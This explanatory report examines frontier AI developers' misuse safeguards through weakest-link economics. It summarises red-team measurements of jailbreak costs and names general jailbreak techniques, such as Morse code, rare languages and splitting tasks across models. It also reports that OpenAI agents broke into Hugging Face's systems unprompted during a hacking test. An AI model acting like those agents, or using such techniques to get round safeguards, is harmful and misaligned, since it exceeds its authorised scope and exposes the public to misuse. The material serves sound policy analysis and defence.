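# Misuse safeguards among a few frontier AI developers, and the problem of the weakest one

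## What are misuse safeguards, and which developers have to maintain them?

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers take to stop people from using their models to do serious harm. This report concerns the frontier developers, a small number of companies whose models are among the most capable. These models can answer expert questions, write software and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model that finds a security hole in a hospital's network for the hospital's own engineers could find the same hole for a blackmailer. Each developer mostly decides for itself whom its models will help, and with what.

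### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example to break into a power company's computers or make a nerve agent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions and from wider effects such as disruption of the labour market. Its malicious use category also includes scams, fake intimate images and manipulation. Developers keep their strictest safeguards for misuse that could do damage on a very large scale, namely cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

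A model can also do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explained the precautions around the company's newest model, treats this as a separate route to harm with its own defences. This had already happened earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that act over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, during a hacking test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was a failure of control rather than misuse, though some of the same monitoring guards against both.

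### Why developers came to depend on safeguards

A developer can argue that a model will not help an attacker either because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because safeguards keep attackers from using it. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, described how that changed. Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) in May, OpenAI in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August each said that its most powerful model might have dangerous abilities in biology. From then on, their case for release rested on safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the earlier assurances had been weak too, because the companies' own test reports did not support them.

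Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the 5.2 models in November.

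It is hard to say how far off the higher threshold is. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked on scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, while the equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but complained that Anthropic had never said which result would count as crossing it. That seems a fair complaint, because the threshold is clearly defined in words but the company that wants to release a model still judges whether the model has met it.

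In cybersecurity the evidence is more direct, because a tester can see whether an attack works. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, the highest on its scale. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it assembled 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained with fewer restrictions than ordinary users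 face. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model at the High level, one step below Critical. For a Critical model, it requires them during development as well.

Defenders want the same ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work, to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has already released fixes for many of them. A developer that refused all such work would leave those flaws open, and most of the complexity in the safeguards comes from trying to help defenders while refusing attackers.

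### The layers of protection

No single measure does this reliably, so developers combine several. One is to train the model itself to refuse. After a model's initial training, developers train it further on examples of requests it should decline, and reward the responses that human or automated graders prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, acknowledges that this changes the model's surface behaviour without removing the underlying ability. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that the model uses that ability anyway. Bengio and colleagues describe jailbreaks that put the request in Morse code, ask in a language that is rare in the training data, or break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Many current models resist most of these, but attackers keep finding new ones. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks,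 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still let through about one in twelve, and a determined attacker will make more attempts than that.

Developers surround the model with filters, usually called classifiers, which score the user's request and the model's reply for signs of danger. Some are ordinary language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are smaller models trained only for that job, fast enough to check a reply as the main model writes it and stop it partway through. Probes, which take the least compute, look for patterns in the main model's internal calculations that suggest harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's trained classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks by hired testers looking for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable trick that defeats the safeguards for most harmful requests in a field.

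Filters also block people with legitimate requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters to err on the side of caution. It estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Blocked users still get an answer, but from an older, less capable model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and, in the current version, Opus 5 for biology). Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, but outsiders would have to run their own tests to confirm this.

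A filter that looks at one exchange at a time can miss an attacker who spreads the work over many. Developers therefore keep logs and monitor accounts for patterns across conversations, and they can warn a user, close the account or, in serious cases, go to the police. They can also use what they find to adjust the inner layers of safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Monitoring reduces privacy, since it depends on keeping and sometimes reading what people type.

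Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another under a false name. Identity checks, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC) checks, tie an account to a real person or firm. To use GPT-6 Cyber, individual researchers need an invitation and must prove their identity on camera, sign a legal declaration and log in with a physical security key, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. Ordinary chatbot accounts have no comparable requirements.

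A developer that knows who its customers are can give some of them more access than others, an arrangement known as tiered access. Anthropic uses it for its top models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations must apply and pass verification to use it directly. Tiers make strict defaults easier to accept, because a legitimate researcher whom the filters keep blocking can apply for the looser version. They also make each verified customer a target, because a thief who takes over that customer's account gets the looser version.

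### What happens when the developer does not run the model

Most of these layers work only while the developer controls access to the model. That depends on what the developer does with the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users send requests to it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. People often call such models open source, but People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) points out that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The training data and code usually stay private.

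Filters, account monitoring, identity checks and access tiers all work on requests that pass through the operator's servers. The developer can't apply them to a downloaded copy, because the person running it sends the developer no requests. Only safeguards built into the weights come with the copy. These include trained refusals, which a skilled user can train away, sometimes with a few dozen examples, and any gaps in the model's knowledge that the developer created by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

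An open-weight developer can put filters on its own hosted service, and so can a cloud company that offers the model, but those filters apply only to people who use those services. If a tester discovers a serious jailbreak in a hosted model, the operator can change the filters for every user at once. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall or change the copies other people have downloaded.

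Publishing weights has large benefits, which are much of the reason developers do it. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers can examine the model directly, communities can adapt it to languages the big companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. There is also a commercial reason. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) observed in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that giving away the weights let the model spread on other companies' machines.

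If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the model could suddenly become much like an open-weight one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft.

### The developers

As of December 2026, the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta release their main models mostly in hosted form. A developer can switch between hosting its models and publishing their weights, or do both. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of weights, through its Llama series, before it moved its main models to hosted release. OpenAI published two smaller open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019.

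The developers that mostly publish their weights are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Xiaomi in China, and Mistral in France. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn, in the same week that Mistral released the weights of its Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. These are strong models. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the hosted models with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, on a fixed scale that the engineer Sebastian Raschka uses to compare releases over time, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

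Alibaba and Tencent fall in between. Alibaba announced in the summer that it would publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported. In November it released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max Preview, by subscription only and did not say whether it would publish the weights. Tencent published the weights of a preview of its Hy4 model in August and has promised those of the finished version. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of the Chinese companies' strategies, describes both moves. A company that publishes one model's weights may well withhold the next one's, and the reverse has also happened.

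The two groups also differ in what they have promised. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the research organisation METR, listed twelve companies that had published a policy for handling severe risks from their models. All five of the mostly hosted developers were on the list, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Mistral, Alibaba and Tencent were not. Publishing a policy does not prove that a company's safeguards are good, and a company without one may still have safeguards, but outsiders have fewer public commitments to hold it to.

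If one of these twelve developers turns someone away, that person can try the other eleven, and some of them offer models that run unmonitored. If attackers do this, the group's overall protection may fall towards that of its least careful member, however much the others spend on safeguards.

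## When is a group only as safe as its least careful member?

The answer depends on how the developers' efforts combine. In economics, a public good is a benefit, such as clean air, that everyone shares and no one can keep from others. Protection from misuse is largely a public good, because a developer's filter that stops an attack on a hospital protects the hospital whether or not it is a customer. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the ordinary case, in which people's contributions to a public good add up, with two others in which they don't.

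### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In the ordinary case, a group's total benefit is the sum of its members' contributions. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions helps the climate equally, whichever country does it. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the total. If each farmer on a low-lying island maintains the dyke in front of his own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others build. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution matters. When several laboratories look for a vaccine, the public needs only one to succeed.

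The rule affects how tempting it is to free ride, or leave the work to others. A farmer who neglects his stretch of dyke floods his own field too, so he has a reason to maintain it. A laboratory can more easily wait and hope that another one finds the vaccine. Free riding should be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute one after another under each of the three rules, and the results strongly confirmed this prediction.

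Few real goods follow the weakest-link rule exactly. Water that comes over one low stretch of dyke may flood only the nearest fields, so the higher stretches still give some protection. The economist Richard Cornes called such cases weaker-link goods, in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones add something. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find that weaker-link goods are common where countries have to act together.

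In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule to basic safeguards and monitoring, because unsafe development in one place can endanger people everywhere. They treat shared standards for testing models as a sum, because many parties have to build them together, and a breakthrough in safety research as a best shot, because everyone can use it.

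### The minimum-effort game

Economists study the weakest-link rule with the minimum-effort game. Each player i chooses an effort e_i without knowing what the others will choose, and then receives

u_i = a·min(e) − b·e_i

where min(e) is the lowest effort that anyone in the group chose. The number a is what each player gains when that minimum rises by one unit, b is what a unit of the player's own effort costs, and a is greater than b.

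Suppose every player has chosen the same effort. A player who raises effort by one unit loses b and gains nothing, because the others' effort still sets the minimum. A player who lowers effort by one unit saves b but also lowers the minimum and so loses a, which is larger. Every common level of effort is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone. All players would do best at the highest level, but a group at a low level can remain there because no member gains by raising effort first.

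In the classic experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), students at Texas A&M University played the game for money. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In groups of 14 to 16, each student picked an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. They could not talk, and after each round they learned only the lowest number anyone had picked. With a at 20 cents, b at 10 cents and a fixed 60 cents on top, each student earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got 10 cents.

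The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% were at effort 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, and 84% of those students went straight to 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were at 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the payoffs, and they lowered their effort because they doubted one another. Pairs that stayed together did far better under the same payoffs, with 90% reaching effort 7 within seven rounds. Pairs that changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

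A little arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1, and thinks that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 in the first case and 10 cents in the second, while choosing 1 earns 70 cents either way. Choosing 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half (in general, above b/a). With one partner, the partner only has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With 14 others who choose independently, each has to be about 95% likely to choose 7, so a student could think well of the whole group and still be right to choose 1.

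*When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that other researchers have repeated the collapse with groups as small as six. It also describes several ways to avoid it. More groups coordinated on high effort when experimenters raised the reward for it and left the reward for low effort unchanged. Lowering the cost of effort also helped, as did letting players send each other short messages about what they intended to do. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber started with small groups, which find high effort easier to sustain, and gradually added newcomers. Some of the resulting large groups coordinated well, which groups that began large never did, but coordination eventually collapsed in many of the grown groups.

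Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because people outside can usually talk, watch each other and meet again. They concede that little research has checked the experiments against real situations. Still, the conditions they list fit frontier developers fairly well. There are about a dozen such developers, they publish much of what they do, and some already meet in the Frontier Model Forum. If misuse were only a minimum-effort game, there would be good reason to expect developers to reach a high level of safeguards and stay there.

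### The cheapest model that is capable enough

For the attacker's side of the problem, the weakest-link rule is a good first approximation. An attacker needs a model that is capable enough, and among those he will pick the one that costs him least, counting money, time, skill and the risk of arrest. The group's protection against a given attack is therefore

P = min(c_i), taken over the models i that can do the task,

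where c_i is the attacker's cost of getting that help from model i. Testers have measured some of these costs on real models, but an invented example is enough to show how the formula behaves. Three developers have models, A, B and C, whose safeguards cost $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to defeat.

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
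| C's safeguards become ten times as costly to defeat | $100 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| A's safeguards become ten times as costly to defeat | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| A cannot do the task | – | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

C's developer spends heavily on its improvement, but it makes no difference to the attacker. The same proportional improvement at A multiplies the protection by ten. If A's safeguards became a hundred times as costly to defeat, the protection would still stop at $1,000, because the attacker would move to B.

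In the last row, the badly guarded model cannot do the task, so it drops out of the minimum and B becomes the weak link. Each kind of attack therefore has its own minimum. Almost any current model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so the least careful of a great many developers sets the level of protection against that kind of fraud. Very few models can find an unknown flaw in a well-defended system and exploit it unaided, so only the developers of those models count for that attack. A careless developer further back does not add to the risk of such an attack until its own models catch up.

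Attackers also have means other than AI. If a criminal could hire a human expert to do the same job for $5,000, no improvement in model safeguards would raise his cost above $5,000. Safeguards can at most make an attack as hard as it would be without the models.

The formula assumes that attackers know which model is easiest to misuse and can get access to it. Some will not, so protection is a weaker-link good and C's extra spending stops a few of them. The formula also assumes that the attacker uses one model for the whole job. A patient attacker could give the innocent-looking parts to a strong, well-guarded model and only the plainly harmful parts to a weak one, which would make the true protection lower than the formula gives.

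### More developers, more chances of a lapse

Keeping every developer's safeguards in place also becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose that each of five developers has a 95% chance of keeping its safeguards in place in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is about 77% for one year (0.95⁵) and 46% for three years running (0.95¹⁵). With twelve developers, these figures fall to about 54% and 16%. For five developers to have a 90% chance of going three years without a lapse, each would need to be about 99.3% reliable every year.

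The assumption of independence is questionable. If each developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a lapse but lapses tend to happen together, perhaps because a funding shortage hits everyone, the chance that all five avoid one in a given year is higher than 0.77, though at most 0.95. If lapses never coincide, it is 0.75. Years are not independent either. A company that was careful last year will probably be careful this year, so 0.46 is too low. But one developer's lapse might push its rivals to lapse too, in which case 95% is too high for them.

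How long a lapse lasts matters too. A developer can restore weakened filters on a hosted model within days, but it cannot recall published weights.

### The lax developer may not share the loss

The minimum-effort game differs from AI development in who bears the loss. In the experiment, a student who chose 1 lowered her own earnings along with everyone else's. But if an attacker uses a weakly safeguarded AI model to shut down a power grid, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the developer's safeguards. Meanwhile, the developer may have gained customers who were tired of being refused elsewhere.

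Both effects fit into the game's formula. There, a is a player's own gain from a higher minimum, which for a developer may be a small part of what the public gains. If a falls below b, a developer that lowers its effort saves more than it loses, whatever the others do, and the whole group ends up at the lowest level of effort.

Competition for customers can produce the same slide even when a stays above b. Keep the numbers from the experiment, and suppose that each player also wins 15 cents of business from the others for every unit its effort is below their average, and loses 15 cents for every unit above it. If everyone starts at 7, a player who drops to 6 loses 20 cents through the lower minimum, saves 10 cents of effort and gains 15 cents of business, for a net gain of 5 cents. Dropping all the way to 1 earns it $1.60 instead of $1.30. The same holds from any starting point, so every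 player does best at 1 whatever the others do, and they all end up with 70 cents. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody did.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar logic to how fast companies develop AI, rather than how well they guard it. In its model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and each takes into account only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. In the illustrative calibration, which is not a forecast, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. Gan's companies race even though a catastrophe would destroy all of their businesses. A developer whose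 model helps an attacker may well survive the attack, so it could have even less reason to be careful.

How closely real developers fit this picture is uncertain. A company whose model contributed to a disaster would face lawsuits and lose business, and some customers surely prefer a careful supplier. Safeguards may also cause little disruption, since Anthropic expected its filters to interrupt only a small share of sessions. A lax developer would probably gain the most business from customers whose legitimate work the filters keep blocking, such as security researchers and biologists.

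The remedy depends on which game the developers are playing. In a minimum-effort game, the players mainly need reassurance. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, show that each player can safely commit to matching the lowest effort among the others, and that once everyone is making the highest effort, nobody gains by backing out. In a prisoner's dilemma, where contributing is a net loss to the contributor, they find that conditional commitments can still work, but each player would want to escape its commitment afterwards. Their solution is a computer program that holds everyone's deposits and pays them out automatically. Developers can't deposit a misuse filter this way, so in a prisoner's dilemma they would need another way to make their promises binding.

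In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) studied taxes and rewards meant to make computer users invest properly in security. They proved that no such scheme can always produce the best level of investment, get everyone to join voluntarily and pay for itself, because users who stay out still benefit from the better security of those who join. One of their two proofs uses the weakest-link rule. A scheme can meet all three conditions in particular cases, but a general solution needs either compulsory participation or outside money.

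### Honest mistakes

One member can also undo a group's caution without gaining anything by it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. For example, five developers, all concerned only for the public good, might each consider publishing the weights of a similar model. Publication would in fact do more harm than good, but the evidence is unclear, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%, and with twelve developers it is 72%. The developer that publishes will tend to be the one that was most overoptimistic.

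Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group should give weight to the others' judgement before acting alone, for example by pooling their evidence or following the majority. That could stop a developer that has honestly misjudged the danger, but it would do little about one that understands the danger and expects to profit anyway. Having to pay for any harm could deter the second developer, but would have little effect on one that sincerely expects no harm. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell the two apart, because a company that publishes a risky model for commercial reasons can give the same public justification as one that believes it.

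## How much do safeguards differ, and do attackers move to the weakest model?

The costs in the example of developers A, B and C were invented, but FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has estimated real ones. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks against the main models of four companies. It estimated that an attacker would have to spend about $58 to get reliably past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no reliable attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000.

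### How FAR.AI arrived at its prices

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are for technical details that have little or no innocent use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful. The team then built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software made 1,000 of the jailbreaks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

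Trying every candidate on every request would have been impractical, so the team dropped the weak ones early. They tried a candidate on all 72 requests in a field only if it worked on at least half of a small sample and then at least half of a larger one. A candidate that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that field.

Software also graded the answers. The team checked 600 of them by hand and found that the software had marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The success counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

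| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost is the average amount spent trying random candidate jailbreaks until one is universal. About one candidate in 16 worked on Grok and about one in 56 on Gemini. The costs differ somewhat more than these success rates do, presumably because each attempt on Gemini cost more and because the team corrected for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.

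The team had no successes to average for the two models that resisted every attempt, so it calculated a statistical lower bound on the attacker's cost. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. An attacker should therefore expect to need at least 330 or so attempts, and random search may never succeed. The $14,000 is probably the least an attacker would have to spend on random search.

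FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the bound at $14,200, about 245 times the cost for Grok and about 50 times the cost for Gemini.

Safeguards also differ by field within a single model. For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. In biology, the expert's candidates had produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, while safeguards in the other four fields were no better than before or worse.

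### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which it prepared in advance and did not adjust to the model's replies. Attacks that adapt to their target cost more to run, but Timm and colleagues expect them to work better against the best-defended models. The figures for Claude and GPT are therefore weak evidence of how those models would fare against a patient, skilled attacker. The estimates also exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so an attacker who didn't already have it would pay more. This makes the estimates better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

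Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He has a point, since FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, and some may have been useless. But FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in a dangerous field, and Timm and colleagues cite research in which highly capable models lost little of their ability when jailbroken. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment.

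The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found jailbreaks in every leading system it has examined, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of its researchers (Davies, 2025). AISI's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance, so developers have to invest in safeguards and can't count on them improving as models do.

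Other tests give a broadly similar ranking of developers, although the details depend on the method. Cisco tested 15 hosted models from five companies, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). When testers could continue the conversation after a refusal, they succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against Anthropic's models, nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The highest rate, 88%, was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and switching it on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points. The lowest, about 8%, was for an Amazon model that had done fairly badly when testers made only one attempt.

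An earlier comparison includes two developers that publish weights. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) listed scores on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on which 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.65, DeepSeek's R1 0.47 and xAI's Grok 4 0.40.

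These positions can change quickly. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, runs its own index with a different test. Its *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 entered the index in last place in August 2026. On a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third. FAR.AI has promised to add new models to its ranking as they appear, but all four companies have released newer models than the ones in its July results.

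### Models that help without a jailbreak

Some attackers will not need to break a model's safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, tested what models do when a user simply asks for help. The pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four hosted. The testers worded each request in three ways: with a harmful purpose, with no purpose, and with a claim to be doing research. They sent each version once, did not try again after a refusal, and graded nearly 2,500 answers across 26 kinds of terrorist misuse.

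About a third of the answers gave more help with making a weapon or planning an attack than an ordinary web search would. Models refused 57% of requests, and in 15% of cases they warned about the danger but still answered. They complied with 17% of requests with a stated harmful aim and 42% of those that mentioned research. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but helped with roughly two-thirds of those on subjects such as avoiding detection. Nine of the 27 models gave at least one accurate and usable answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

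Hosted models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones, though the sample's four hosted models are too few to say much about hosted models in general. The two safest were Claude and Falcon 3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Third parties had deliberately removed the safety training from two other open-weight models in the sample, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon's good score applies only to the version its developer released, and an attacker can look for an altered copy instead.

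### Have attackers switched models?

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says an attacker refused by one model will likely try others. It infers this from the gap between models and did not observe it. The differences in cost give attackers a reason to switch models but don't show that they do.

The most convincing evidence that attackers move to the weakest model would be records of the same people switching models. A suspect's computer might hold chat logs in which one model refuses a request and another then answers it, or two companies might match their records of a banned user. Researchers could also look for a group that changed models soon after a developer tightened its filters. Finding attackers on a badly guarded model is weaker evidence, because they may have chosen it for its price or because it was the one they could get.

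The largest recent case has this weakness. On 17 October 2026 a hacking group with links to China, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, began using ARTEX, a program that lets AI models carry out break-ins under a human operator's direction. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, mostly with DeepSeek's model, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had broken into about 140 of the organisations, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports, but the company has confirmed what the attackers did once inside at only nine.

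CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before, so there is no known earlier model that the group could have switched from. Price alone might explain its choice of model. In one break-in, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so every extra dollar a provider charged per million tokens could have added up to $1,400 to the cost.

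However, the group could have changed models easily. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can work with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. If one company cut off an operator, the operator could probably keep the same tools and connect them to another company's model. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.

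The closest thing to evidence of displacement comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm that has obtained hackers' scripts and logs. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and has very weak safeguards against hacking. He said they also want Western models, but those take much more effort to get past. Displacement would require a motive like this, but this is an analyst's explanation, and the hackers had other reasons too. DeepSeek is cheap to run, while TeamT5 had seen no attacks using the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them. Anthropic also blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so some of these hackers might have had trouble getting Claude regardless of its filters.

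Other attackers have kept using the guarded models. NDTV also describes a group that deceived Anthropic's Claude Code about the purpose of the work and used it to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. A small company that sells hacking tools used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. In September 2025, according to Anthropic, Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code against 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. These groups evidently thought a more capable model was worth the effort of deceiving it.

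Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in north-eastern Nigeria, seems to have both switched between AI assistants and tried to get around their safeguards. University of Cambridge researchers found evidence that its members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave, adds that the group used language models to develop explosives and trained members of different cells to jailbreak the models. Using six assistants is consistent with switching after a refusal, but members may also have used whichever one was available. The training suggests that they did not always switch when an assistant refused.

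Attackers may often find it easier to keep trying the same model than to switch to a weaker one. In a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, four popular chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) all refused at first to help plan an attack, but investigators got a viable plan from each of them in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). The test used the consumer versions of spring 2026, and the plans were for bombings and attacks on the power grid, whereas developers have put their strongest filters on biology and hacking. Attackers have the most reason to switch models in fields where the best safeguards are hardest to beat.

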